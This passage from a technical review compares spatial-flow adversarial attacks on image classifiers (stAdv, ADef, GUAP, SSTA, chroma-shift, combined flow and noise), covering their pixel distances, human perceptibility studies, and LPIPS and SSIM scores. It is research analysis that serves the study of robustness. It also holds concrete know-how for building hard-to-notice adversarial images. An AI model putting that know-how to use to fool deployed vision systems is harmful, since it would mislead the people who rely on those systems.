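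Neither 2018 paper gives running times. For additive attacks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed their linear steps against the penalised optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues. On one MNIST network, the linear steps took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with more than 4 seconds for the optimisation, and made slightly smaller changes. The difference in speed between ADef and stAdv is probably smaller, because stAdv with a fixed penalty weight solves only one optimisation problem per image, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues solves a series of them.

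stAdv gives finer control over the result. Its optimiser can accept a rough patch where that helps most, and it keeps smoothing the flow after the label has changed. ADef applies the same filter everywhere and stops at the first wrong label, without going back to remove displacements that later steps made unnecessary. Wherever it stops, the wrong label may lead only narrowly, as with stAdv at $\kappa = 0$.

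A loss is also easier to extend, for example with the heat-map term in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, whereas ADef would need another equation at every step. *Joint Adversarial Training*, however, criticises stAdv for not directly limiting deformation. ADef doesn't directly limit it during the search either, but the ADef paper reports the maximum displacement in pixels and rejects fields above a stated limit.

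No published test seems to compare both attacks on the same trained network. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes both, but stAdv is the only earlier flow attack in its experiments. The closest comparison comes from the original papers, because MNIST-B has the same layers as Xiao and colleagues' model C. stAdv succeeded on 100.00% of images on model C, and ADef on 99.51% on MNIST-B. stAdv probably had to reach a chosen label, which is harder, but it could move pixels any distance, while ADef had to stay within 3 pixels. The two groups also trained their networks separately, so a difference of half a percentage point doesn't show which attack is stronger.

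## How far warped images lie from the originals in pixel values

ADef's 3-pixel limit applies to how far pixels move and does not directly restrict how much their values change. Alaifari and colleagues measured the change in values as the L-infinity distance between each successfully attacked image and its original, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and reported the mean. The last column shows their averages divided by a common bound for additive attacks.

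| Network | Mean L-infinity distance | Common bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 0.7455 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| MNIST-B | 0.7654 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.2039 | 2/255 | 26 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 0.1882 | 2/255 | 24 |

Warping changes the pixel values of digits far more than those of photographs, but the ratio of change to bound is larger for photographs because their bound is 38 times smaller. With 4/255 as the ImageNet bound, the ratios fall to 13 and 12. Even the easiest targets can lie outside the bound. When Alaifari and colleagues deformed one handwritten 9 into each of the other digits, the distance ranged from 0.55 for the 4, which needed the least movement, to 1.00 for the 6.

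By this measure, flow attacks do land far outside the usual Lp balls. The L-infinity distance exaggerates the gap, though, particularly on photographs.

### One strong edge pixel sets the L-infinity distance

A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and the L-infinity distance depends only on the one that changes most. In a warped image, that value usually belongs to a pixel on a strong edge.

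In ADef's results, the L-infinity distance grows roughly in proportion to the displacement. On Inception-v3, the mean distance rises from 0.16 without a smoothing filter to 0.37 with the widest one, but its ratio to the mean maximum displacement stays between 0.31 and 0.34. The largest change in a photograph is therefore about a third of the full range for each pixel of displacement. The ratio is higher for digits, about 0.62 on MNIST-A and 0.71 on MNIST-B, because they have sharper edges.

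These are ratios of averages, so they give only a rough idea of how small a flow would have to be to stay inside the ball. On MNIST, with a bound of 0.3, the longest displacement could be 0.4 to 0.5 pixel. On ImageNet, with a bound of 2/255, it could be only about 0.02 pixel.

### The L2 distance when only edges change

The L2 distance also depends on how many values change. If $k$ values change by $m$ each and the rest stay the same, the L-infinity distance is $m$ and the L2 distance is $m\sqrt{k}$. An additive attack that changes all $n$ values by its full allowance $\varepsilon$ has an L2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, the largest possible inside its L-infinity ball. The ratio of the two L2 distances is

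$$\frac{m\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}} = \frac{m}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

The first factor is the L-infinity ratio from the table. The second shrinks it according to the share of values that change.

Shifting a white bar, 20 pixels tall and three wide, sideways by 0.75 pixel on a black 28-by-28 image brightens one column of 20 pixels by 0.75 and darkens another by the same amount. The L-infinity distance is 0.75, which is close to ADef's average on MNIST and 2.5 times the bound of 0.3. But the L2 distance is $0.75\sqrt{40} \approx 4.7$, little more than half of the $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$ that an additive attack with that bound can reach.

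Suppose a photograph has a single straight edge running the full 299 pixels from top to bottom, and the flow changes all three colour values of each pixel along one side of it by 0.2. The L-infinity distance is then 0.2, about 26 times the limit for an additive attack that can change each value by at most 2/255. The L2 distance is $0.2\sqrt{897} \approx 6.0$, only 1.5 times the 4.1 that the additive attack could reach. If the edge were shorter than about 137 pixels, the flow's L2 distance would be less than 4.1.

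A single edge matters more in CIFAR-10 images because they are small. Moving a black-white edge that spans all 32 pixels by 0.3 pixel gives an L2 distance of 2.9, compared with at most 1.7 inside the 8/255 ball. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tests CIFAR-10 networks against additive attacks with an L2 bound of 1, and this warped image would be nearly three times as far from the original as that bound allows.

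Real photographs have many edges and a lot of texture, so these examples probably understate the distance. Additive attacks, however, seldom change every pixel by the full amount allowed. Measurements are needed to compare the two kinds of attack.

### Published L2 distances

Few papers on flow attacks report an L2 distance. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* calls Lp distances "not applicable" to warped images and uses measures computed by neural networks instead. *SSTA* reports mean squared errors for three flow attacks on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. It also reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic form of the same error that gives less weight to the images with the largest changes. Both measures can be converted to L2 distances.

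| Flow attack | L2 distance from mean squared error | L2 distance from mean PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv, whole image | 14.9 | 12.5 |
| Chroma-shift, colour channels only | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| SSTA, main object only | 2.2 | 1.3 |

An additive attack that changes each pixel value by at most 2/255 can move an image of this size an L2 distance of at most 3.0. The limit rises to 6.1 with a bound of 4/255 and 12.2 with 8/255. The stAdv images are further from the originals than the 8/255 limit. The SSTA images are closer than the 2/255 limit, although the attack succeeded on at least 99.86% of images against each of five networks. They could still violate the 2/255 bound, because a few edge pixels may change by more than that.

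Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used smaller stAdv flows in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, where they attacked the similarity metric LPIPS instead of a classifier. LPIPS first judged which of two distorted copies of a 64-by-64 reference patch was closer to the reference, and the attack then altered that copy until the judgement flipped. The distances below are root-mean-square changes, in levels out of 255, averaged over the successful attacks.

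| Attack on LPIPS | Share of judgements flipped | Mean change (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 41% | 2.4 |
| FGSM | 64% | 2.4 |
| PGD | 78% | 1.3 |

Here stAdv changed the patches about as much as FGSM did and less than twice as much as PGD. Its average change was also below 3.8 levels, PGD's limit for each value. The comparison favours stAdv somewhat, because stAdv failed on more than half of the patches, and those probably needed larger flows. Still, an optimised flow can cause only a small L2 change.

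Laidlaw and colleagues compared stAdv with four other attacks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and found that Lp distances varied widely between attacks that were about equally visible. They conclude that training a network within a single Lp ball would require a huge bound to cover all five attacks, and that the network would perform poorly. The five attacks included recolouring, which can change every pixel, so this conclusion isn't based only on flow attacks.

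### What stAdv's reported flow sizes imply

For their own images, Xiao and colleagues give no pixel-value distances. They report the root-mean-square displacement instead, which for an image of $n$ pixels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \left(\Delta u_p^2 + \Delta v_p^2\right)}.$$

The paper doesn't state the unit of its average displacements. The table converts them under the two likely readings, pixels and coordinates from −1 to 1. These conversions are not in the paper. The figures in brackets show how much a displacement of that length would change a pixel on an edge between black and white, in levels out of 255.

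| Images | Reported size | If in pixels | If in coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-style, 299 × 299 | 0.000211 | 0.0002 pixel (0.05) | 0.03 pixel (8) |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 0.00276 | 0.003 pixel (0.7) | 0.04 pixel (11) |
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 0.0518 | 0.05 pixel (13) | 0.73 pixel (185) |

A few displacements might be much longer than the average, but the average limits how long they can be. If only one pixel moved, its displacement would be the reported size times $\sqrt{n}$. For the photographs, reading the reported size in pixels gives 0.000211 × 299 = 0.063 pixel. ADef's longest displacement on the same type of network, Inception-v3, averaged 0.53 pixel without smoothing, more than eight times as long. ADef searches for short flows and accepts any wrong label, while Xiao and colleagues' attack had to reach a chosen one, so it is hard to see how their flows could be so much smaller.

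Rounding makes the pixel reading even less likely. Under Jordan and colleagues' Lemma 1, a displacement of length $d$ changes a value by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$, and the change reaches that limit only at a corner with full contrast. Under the pixel reading, at most about 2,070 of a photograph's 89,401 pixels could therefore change by half a level, the minimum needed to show up after rounding to 8 bits. An ordinary photograph has far fewer black-white corners than that in the right places.

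The figures are therefore probably in coordinates, though the paper doesn't confirm this. If so, a typical displacement in the photographs is about 0.03 pixel. The L2 distance is then about 1.6 if neighbouring pixels differ by 25 levels where the flow acts, and about 5.4 if they differ by a third of the full range, as they do at ADef's strongest edges. The largest L2 distance inside the 2/255 ball is 4.1 for an image of this size, so the warped photographs would be at a similar distance.

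This doesn't fit well with the distance of 14.9 implied by *SSTA*'s measurements of stAdv. That distance corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 9.8 levels, which would require a typical displacement of about 0.4 pixel if neighbouring pixels differ by 25 levels. The flows in that test must have been much larger than those in Xiao and colleagues' examples, where they searched for the penalty weight that gave the least deformation. The distance between stAdv images and their originals can evidently vary widely with the settings.

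### Small flows as edge-shaped additive changes

Many successful flows on photographs move every pixel by less than one pixel. ADef's longest displacement averaged about 0.6 pixel on both ImageNet networks, and one printed example has a maximum of only 0.061 pixel. The attack in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* warps only the colour channels. With both components of every displacement kept below one pixel, it reached the chosen label 86.8% of the time on photographs, compared with 96.1% without the limit.

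For displacements this short, the first-order formula is reasonably accurate, so adding the displacement times the image gradient to the original would give nearly the same picture. The flow attack is therefore partly an additive attack whose changes can come only from the image's own edges and texture. This agrees with the local shuffling that Sun and colleagues observed.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the photographs on which L2 attacks succeeded only partly overlapped with those on which stAdv, a flow attack, succeeded. The bounds they chose may partly explain this, since a larger L2 bound would have let the additive attack succeed on more images. But flow attacks can also make large changes along a few edges, which an additive attack with a small L-infinity bound cannot.

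### When the images are far outside the ball

Contrast and resolution strongly affect how much the pixel values change. MNIST digits go from black to white within a pixel or two, so a displacement of half a pixel can already exceed the loosest commonly used bound. An edge in a large photograph usually spreads over several pixels. Enlarging an image to four times its width and height with smooth interpolation reduces both the difference between neighbouring pixels and the change caused by a displacement of 0.3 pixel to about a quarter.

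The cap on displacement matters just as much. With the CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, Lemma 1 guarantees that a warped image stays within the bound only if neither component of any displacement exceeds about 0.016 pixel. Jordan and colleagues allow 1.6 pixels, a hundred times as much, which is enough for a pixel to take the full value of its neighbour. Movements of the whole picture are larger still. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), Rowe, Thérien and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured the L1 (sum of absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity distances. None of the transformed images fell within the usual bounds.

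The claim that warped images lie far from the originals in pixel values is weakest for large photographs warped by only a few hundredths of a pixel. Such an image can exceed the L-infinity limit of 2/255 at its sharpest edges, even though its L2 distance from the original is no greater than that of many images within the limit.

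## Whether people notice the change

At least three studies have tested stAdv images on people, all using photographs. In two, participants chose which of two images looked more realistic, and in the other they judged whether two images looked the same.

### The 2018 user study

Xiao and colleagues warped 600 photographs from the ImageNet-compatible competition set and hired viewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each trial, a warped photograph and its original appeared side by side for 2 seconds. The viewer then had unlimited time to say which had looked more realistic. Each viewer could do at most 50 trials, and each pair received about five judgements.

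In total, 93 workers made 2,740 judgements. They picked the warped image 47.01% of the time (±1.96 percentage points), whereas guessing would give 50%.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the warped images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones. The "almost" is needed because the result, 47.01% ± 1.96 points, is slightly below chance. They don't define the margin, but it is probably a 95% interval, which would be ±1.87 points for 2,740 independent judgements. If so, the interval runs from 45.05% to 48.97% and excludes 50%.

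The effect is small, though. If viewers spot the warped image in a share $d$ of trials and guess in the rest, they pick it in $(1-d)/2$ of all trials. A rate of 47.01% then corresponds to $d \approx 6\%$, and the interval corresponds to $d$ between about 2% and 10%.

Viewers were asked about realism, and they may see that two images differ without knowing which is the original. If the attacker shifted a whole photograph by two pixels, both copies would look equally realistic, so the expected score would be 50% even if every viewer noticed the shift. The protocol comes from research on image synthesis, where the aim is to make a generated picture pass as real. It is suitable for testing attacks whose victims never see the original, but it can't show that the change is invisible.

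Other features of the study also favoured the attack. Participants had only two seconds to compare two photographs. The target was an ordinary Inception-v3 with no defence, and Xiao and colleagues probably tuned the penalty weight to minimise deformation, as they did for their other images from this set. They describe no attention checks, and careless clicking would push the score towards 50%.

### The same question for other attacks

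The study included no additive attack, so it couldn't show whether warped images look better or worse than noisy ones. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test of several attacks, including two that it introduces, which change colour (cAdv) and texture (tAdv). All the attacks were designed to make an undefended ResNet-50 output chosen labels. Each pair of images appeared for 3 seconds, and 598 workers took part. BIM in the table is an additive attack that repeats small FGSM steps.

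| Attack | Trials in which viewers preferred the altered image |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, mean L-infinity distance 0.054 | 50.6% |
| BIM, mean L-infinity distance 0.051 | 49.7% |
| cAdv, four settings | 42.7% to 47.6% |
| stAdv | 47.0% |
| tAdv, four settings | 40.6% to 43.3% |
| BIM, mean L-infinity distance 0.21 | 35.5% |
| BIM, mean L-infinity distance 0.347 | 33.2% |

The stAdv score is almost the same as in 2018. The two weaker additive attacks did slightly better, even though a distance of 0.05 is about 13/255, more than three times the looser of the usual ImageNet bounds. This counts against Xiao and colleagues' claim that stAdv images look more realistic than additive ones. They based that claim on printed examples, with additive changes of up to 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 images.

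The difference of about 3 points is too small to be conclusive, and the scores by class give another reason for doubt. Under BIM, viewers preferred altered pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 75% of the time and those of photocopiers only 27%, although the changes were tiny in both. If each altered image had appeared beside its own original, both figures should have been near 50%. Bhattad and colleagues mention 200 altered images but 600 pairs for each attack, so viewers may sometimes have compared pictures of different things. Their choices would then depend partly on the subject, which would hide small differences between attacks.

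An attack can also score near 50% when its changes are visible. At its best settings, cAdv did about as well as stAdv, but *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks with human participants, reports that cAdv mainly adds distinctive patches of colour. *SCOOTER* covers three colour attacks and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, but no flow attacks. Its predecessor, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), proposes safeguards that would also help in testing warps. Participants must first identify the altered image in at least five pairs. They then rate images on a continuous scale, and six of the images serve as attention checks.

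### Asking whether two images are the same

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which a viewer saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks at three sizes each, with about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs. Viewers also judged some identical pairs and called 4.1% of them different.

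The networks in this study, unlike those in the two realism studies, had been adversarially trained against the attack being tested. The success rates below are the shares of all test images that the network got wrong under attack, including any it would have got wrong anyway.

| Attack | Bound | Pairs called different | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 0.025 | 8% | 28.1% |
| stAdv | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
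| stAdv | 0.1 | 37% | 55.4% |
| Additive, L-infinity | 2/255 | 7% | 30.4% |
| Additive, L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| Additive, L-infinity | 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
| Additive, L2 | 2.4 | 8% | 40.6% |
| Additive, L2 | 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| Additive, L2 | 9.4 | 51% | 88.5% |

The flow bounds are probably in coordinates from −1 to 1. If so, the three bounds would let pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide move up to 2.8, 5.6 and 11.2 pixels in each direction, though most may move much less.

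At the smallest bound, viewers called warped pairs different only about 4 percentage points more often than identical ones. At the largest bound, more than a third of the answers were "different". Allowing for false alarms on identical pairs, the 6% estimated from the 2018 study falls between the rates at the smallest and middle bounds.

In these results, the flow attack was not generally harder to notice than the others. At the middle bound, viewers noticed stAdv more often than either additive attack, and it fooled its network on fewer images. Its success rate also includes ordinary mistakes by the stAdv-trained network, which misclassified 22.9% of clean images, so the attack added only about 12 percentage points at the middle bound. The L-infinity attack at 4/255 added 26 points to its own network's errors. Each attack faced a different network, so the comparison isn't entirely fair,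 but it is the closest available to one at equal visibility. Laidlaw and colleagues found that L2 attacks were the strongest of the five older types for a given level of visibility.

### LPIPS and SSIM scores

Human studies are slow, so researchers also estimate visibility with automatic measures. To compute LPIPS, a program runs both images through a trained network and compares the activations, the numbers that the network's layers produce along the way. In the version Laidlaw and colleagues use, it scales the activations at each position to length 1, divides each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions, and joins the layers into one long list $\phi(x)$. The distance between two images is

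$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

When the network was AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, each attack's average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that viewers called different.

SSIM is an older measure that uses no neural network. It compares small windows at the same position in the two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$:

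$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical images score 1, so $1 - \text{SSIM}$ serves as a distance.

Jordan and colleagues computed both measures for attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained on flow and additive changes together.

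| Attack | Limit | Accuracy under attack | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow only | 1.6 pixels | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| Additive only | 8/255 | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |

The warped images were 77% further from the originals by LPIPS and about twice as far by SSIM. The flow attack also fooled the network more often, so part of the extra distortion may come from its being a stronger attack. A tighter cap on the flow would have lowered both its distortion and its strength. Some attacks that combined both kinds of change had lower distortion scores than either kind alone.

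### Why stronger networks force more visible flows

Jordan and colleagues used a hardened network because undefended ones were too easy to fool for the results to be informative. This choice affects how the images look. In ADef's linear approximation, the shortest flow has overall length $|f|/\|G\|$, where $f$ is the gap in logits and $G$ is the gap's sensitivity to displacement. Adversarial training aims to make the logits change less under attack. If it halves $\|G\|$ and leaves $f$ unchanged, the attacker needs displacements twice as long.

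An attack with a margin loss usually changes an undefended network's label early, and the remaining steps can smooth the flow. The cap on displacement starts to matter when the network is hardened, because many images keep their correct label and the optimiser goes on lengthening displacements until they reach the cap.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same trade-off in human judgements. Raising stAdv's success rate from 28.1% to 55.4% required a bound four times as large, and the share of pairs that viewers called different rose from 8% to 37%. Alaifari and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST, where most of ADef's flows on ordinary networks were well under the 3-pixel limit, but ADef seldom succeeded within that limit on one PGD-trained network. The 47% result from 2018 therefore provides little evidence about how attacks on robust networks look.

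Kang and colleagues accept visible changes because, they argue, real-world attackers often don't need to hide what they have done. They increase the size of their Elastic flow attack until a hardened network's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. On this view, a visible warp can count as a successful attack if a person would still give the image its original label.

### Where LPIPS and SSIM can mislead

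The CIFAR-10 scores don't match viewers' judgments of photographs. The 1.6-pixel cap is 0.1 in coordinates, the same as the largest flow bound in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, if theirs is also in coordinates. At that bound, viewers called 37% of warped pairs different, compared with 39% for additive changes of 8/255. This suggests the two kinds of change are about equally visible, whereas the warped images are much further from the originals when measured by LPIPS and SSIM. The images and networks differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but both measures may also exaggerate how visible a warp is.

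SSIM can fall sharply after a small shift because it compares windows at the same position in both images. Shifting one-pixel black and white stripes by a pixel leaves the means and variances almost unchanged but makes the covariance negative. The score drops from 1 to nearly −1, its minimum, although the pattern looks the same.

LPIPS can misjudge similarity when someone optimises a warp against it. Ghildyal and Liu used stAdv to reverse 4,658 LPIPS similarity judgements. Of these, they kept the 3,327 images whose root-mean-square change was at most 3 levels out of 255, then inspected them and discarded any that might be visibly altered. They considered the changes in the remaining 2,726 images strictly imperceptible. Because LPIPS uses a classifier's activations, a warp aimed at a classifier might also affect LPIPS, though less strongly. Additive attacks reverse LPIPS judgements too, so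 this doesn't necessarily put flows at a disadvantage.

About 18% of the images that passed the 3-level limit failed the visual check and were discarded, so a small average change in pixel values doesn't guarantee that a warp is invisible. Only the researchers made this check.

### When the wrong label is a reasonable reading

An attack is supposed to change the network's label but not the correct one. On handwritten digits, a flow can change both. For example, ADef curved the top of a 4 slightly, which brought it closer to a 9. In the same set of pictures, Alaifari and colleagues also show the opposite case, an original digit that MNIST-B misclassified until ADef deformed it.

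Digits are especially vulnerable to this because the position of their strokes determines how they are read. Closing the top of an open 4 makes it look like a 9. Under ADef's 3-pixel limit, the two sides of a gap can move up to 6 pixels closer together, in an image only 28 pixels wide. The Gaussian filter in the MNIST experiments was half a pixel wide, so it did little to prevent such local changes. An untargeted attack also tends to end at the digit most like the original.

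Xiao and colleagues argue that people barely notice the deformations in their digits because similar ones occur naturally in the dataset. But some naturally handwritten digits are hard to read, so a deformation can look natural and still make the correct label uncertain.

A simple test would be to show people the warped digits without the originals and ask what they read, but none of the three human studies used digits. ADef's success rates on MNIST count every change of label within the 3-pixel limit, so they are upper bounds on how often it caused a real error. The longest displacement in each digit averaged little more than one pixel, so most of the digits probably kept their identity, but none of these studies measured how many did.

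This is much less of a problem with photographs. For many of their printed ResNet-101 examples, Alaifari and colleagues targeted the label that the network had originally ranked 50th, which will seldom be a reasonable label for the image. The correct label is most in doubt for hardened MNIST networks, where successful flows tend to be longest. If a flow really has turned a 4 into a 9, a network that classifies it as a 9 agrees with a person but is still marked wrong, which lowers its robust accuracy.

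## Shared, masked, combined and physical versions of the attack

stAdv and ADef compute a new flow field for each image, may move any pixel in it, and change only where the pixel values come from. Later attacks alter one of these features. Some reuse a single flow field for every image, some confine the movement to one part of the picture, and some add noise or new colours to the warp. Three attacks from 2026 take warping beyond ordinary photo classifiers, to radar images, vision-language models and skull scans.

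### One flow field for every image

A universal attack uses one fixed change to fool a network on most images. The attacker computes this change once and can then reuse it on new images. Earlier universal attacks added the same noise pattern to every image. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) introduced GUAP, which can also apply the same flow field to every image.

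Sharing one flow across many images is harder than sharing noise, because the effect of a displacement depends on the image gradient at that position, which differs between photographs. The same displacement may brighten a pixel in one photograph, darken it in another and leave it unchanged in a third, whereas shared noise changes that pixel by the same amount in all of them.

GUAP trains a small generator network that turns random numbers into a flow field and a noise pattern. Training adjusts the generator so that the target network's loss rises across a whole set of images. The attack takes the logarithm of each image's loss, because otherwise a few badly misclassified images would dominate the average. Instead of a penalty, it sets a limit $\tau$ on roughness:

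$$\max_{j}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \left\|f_p - f_{q_j(p)}\right\|^2} \le \tau,$$

where $f_p$ is the displacement of pixel $p$, $n$ is the number of pixels, and $q_j(p)$ is the neighbour of $p$ in direction $j$ (left, right, up or down). Zhang, Ruan and colleagues go on to state the limit for each pair of neighbours separately, but that doesn't follow from a limit on an average. With $\tau = 0.1$ on a 32-by-32 image, a single pair could differ by 3.2 pixels if all the others matched. The formula doesn't limit uniform shifts at all.

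The table gives the share of test images whose label changed. UAP is an earlier shared-noise attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Attack | Noise bound | $\tau$ | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, ImageNet | GoogLeNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | 0.04 | – | 57.2% | 77.80% | 78.90% |
| GUAP, noise only | 0.04 | 0 | 84.25% | 94.80% | 90.60% |
| GUAP, less noise plus flow | 0.03 | 0.1 | 86.86% | 97.00% | 94.42% |
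| GUAP, same noise plus flow | 0.04 | 0.1 | 89.59% | 99.24% | 97.82% |

Most of the improvement over UAP comes from the generator, which does much better than UAP even without a flow. At the same noise bound, the flow adds 4 to 7 percentage points to the success rate. It also lets the attacker use a quarter less noise and still succeed more often than without it. The CIFAR-10 results may understate the flow's value. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so an attack that made the network give every image the same label would change about 90% of the labels. GUAP is close to that figure.

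The flow helped when training images were scarce. With one image per ImageNet class, 1,000 in all, the strongest version still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 95% of the validation images. Success rates on networks other than the one attacked ranged from 32% to 94%, depending on the pair. The paper's text and table caption differ on which network in each pair was the source, so the results don't show which networks produce the most transferable flows.

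Most of the printed examples look undistorted at $\tau = 0.1$, but Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found that straight lines visibly bend in some pictures above that value. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), they later extended the method to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of a street scene. *Potential Auto-driving Threat* (2022) uses a shared flow field against networks that remove rain from images.

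### Flows confined to the main object

*SSTA* moves only the pixels of the most prominent object. A separate network called TRACER scores each pixel's prominence from 0 to 255, and the attack starts with the region of pixels that score above a high threshold, such as 250. If the attack hasn't succeeded after a set number of steps, it lowers the threshold, which enlarges the region. It also caps displacement at a small value, which it updates during the search. It has no smoothness penalty.

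The attack almost always succeeded and changed pixel values very little. Its average LPIPS distance was 0.0038, compared with 0.1595 for stAdv on the same photographs. Much of this 42-fold difference probably comes from the way stAdv was run. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* reports an LPIPS distance of 0.021 for stAdv on photographs from the same competition set, even though the attack there had to reach chosen labels. The networks, image sizes and possibly the LPIPS software differed between the two tests, but a more than sevenfold gap between the stAdv results suggests that the stAdv flows in the *SSTA* test were much larger than necessary.

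In the human study for *SSTA*, more than 20 participants had up to 100 seconds to compare images with the originals and could zoom in. They judged 89% of the SSTA images unmodified but identified more than 90% of the stAdv images as modified. In the chroma-shift study, which had no time limit, participants called stAdv images the same as the originals 50.5% of the time.

SSTA adds the mask to stAdv and also replaces its smoothness penalty with a tight cap, and the published tests don't separate the effects of these two changes. The mask clearly keeps the background intact, but it may not be responsible for most of the improvement, since stAdv's flows already concentrate on objects with strong edges.

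### Flows in the colour channels

The chroma-shift attack lets the flow act anywhere in the image, but only on colour. It converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, warps the colour channels, and restores the original brightness. The outlines of objects stay where they were, while the colours spill slightly across them. Because people see fine detail mainly through brightness, the attack needs no smoothness penalty.

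On CIFAR-10, chroma-shift fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of images, compared with 97.3% for stAdv. On photographs it succeeded slightly less often than stAdv, 96.1% against 98.8%. Its LPIPS distance was 0.009 on both datasets, less than half of stAdv's 0.021. The additive Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time on both datasets. Its LPIPS distance was higher than chroma-shift's on photographs (0.013) but lower on CIFAR-10 (0.006), so moving colours isn't always less visible than adding well-chosen noise.

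These rates exclude greyish pictures, which have little colour to move. A filter for such pictures removed 1,467 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 97 of 1,000 photographs.

In the human study, 77 people compared ten photographs with altered or unaltered copies. They called unaltered copies the same 87.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for chroma-shifted copies and 50.5% for stAdv copies. The study used only ten photographs, so the exact figures could easily change with a different set.

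Converting the image to greyscale removes nearly all of the attack's effect, because the attack preserves brightness. The conversion also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the photographs.

### Flow plus noise

Combining a flow with noise gives the attacker more images to choose from, and Jordan and colleagues prove that these include images neither attack can produce alone. The proof uses the two contrast thresholds from their lemmas, described earlier. It needs one pixel $p$ in an area flat enough that noise can change it more than the flow can, and one pixel $q$ at an edge sharp enough that the flow can change it more.

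The attacker changes $p$ by the full noise limit and moves $q$ by the full flow limit towards the contrasting neighbour. No permitted flow could change $p$ that much, and no permitted noise could change $q$ that much. The new image is therefore out of reach for either attack on its own. (The printed theorem also allows a contrast exactly at the threshold for $q$, but the flow would then change $q$ by exactly the noise limit, which noise can match.)

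In a photograph of a grey roof against a white sky, for example, noise limited to 8 levels out of 255 can darken a sky pixel from 250 to 242. A flow limited to 0.3 pixel can't change that pixel, because all its neighbours are also 250. At the roofline, the flow can brighten a roof pixel from 100 to 145 by mixing in 30% of the neighbouring sky pixel, while the noise can raise it only to 108.

Jordan and colleagues found both kinds of pixel in every CIFAR-10 image they checked, so the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. The theorem does not establish whether the additional images fool a classifier, so the team tested this by optimising noise and flow together against a network trained on both.

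| Noise limit | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy under attack | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 | 28.20% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 2/255 | 1.6 | 22.03% | 3.45 | 2.57 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding 0.4 pixel of flow to the usual noise lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the images are slightly closer to the originals by both measures. Halving the noise limit and allowing 0.8 pixel of flow also gives lower accuracy than noise alone, with images closer to the originals by both measures. The strongest attack uses both limits in full, but its images are further from the originals than those made with noise alone.

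Adding another kind of change reduces the total distortion, probably because the margin loss stops driving changes once the label is wrong. With a flow at the edges, the attacker can often reach a wrong label before the noise reaches its full size.

Jordan and colleagues also removed the limits and searched for the successful attack with the lowest LPIPS distance. Against a network trained on noise, adding a flow reduced that distance by 32%. This is weaker evidence about visibility, because an attacker who minimises LPIPS may find images that look more altered than their LPIPS distance suggests. The SSIM distance, which the attack did not optimise, also fell, by 36%.

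Attacks with ordinary noise reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 38.14%. Adding rotation and translation lowered it to 18.70%, and adding a per-pixel flow instead lowered it to 5.42%.

### Flow, noise and recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi add a third component, ReColorAdv, the recolouring attack mentioned earlier. If it turns a certain red slightly orange, it does so wherever that red appears in the image. The attacker chooses new colours for a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them to get the new colours for all other points.

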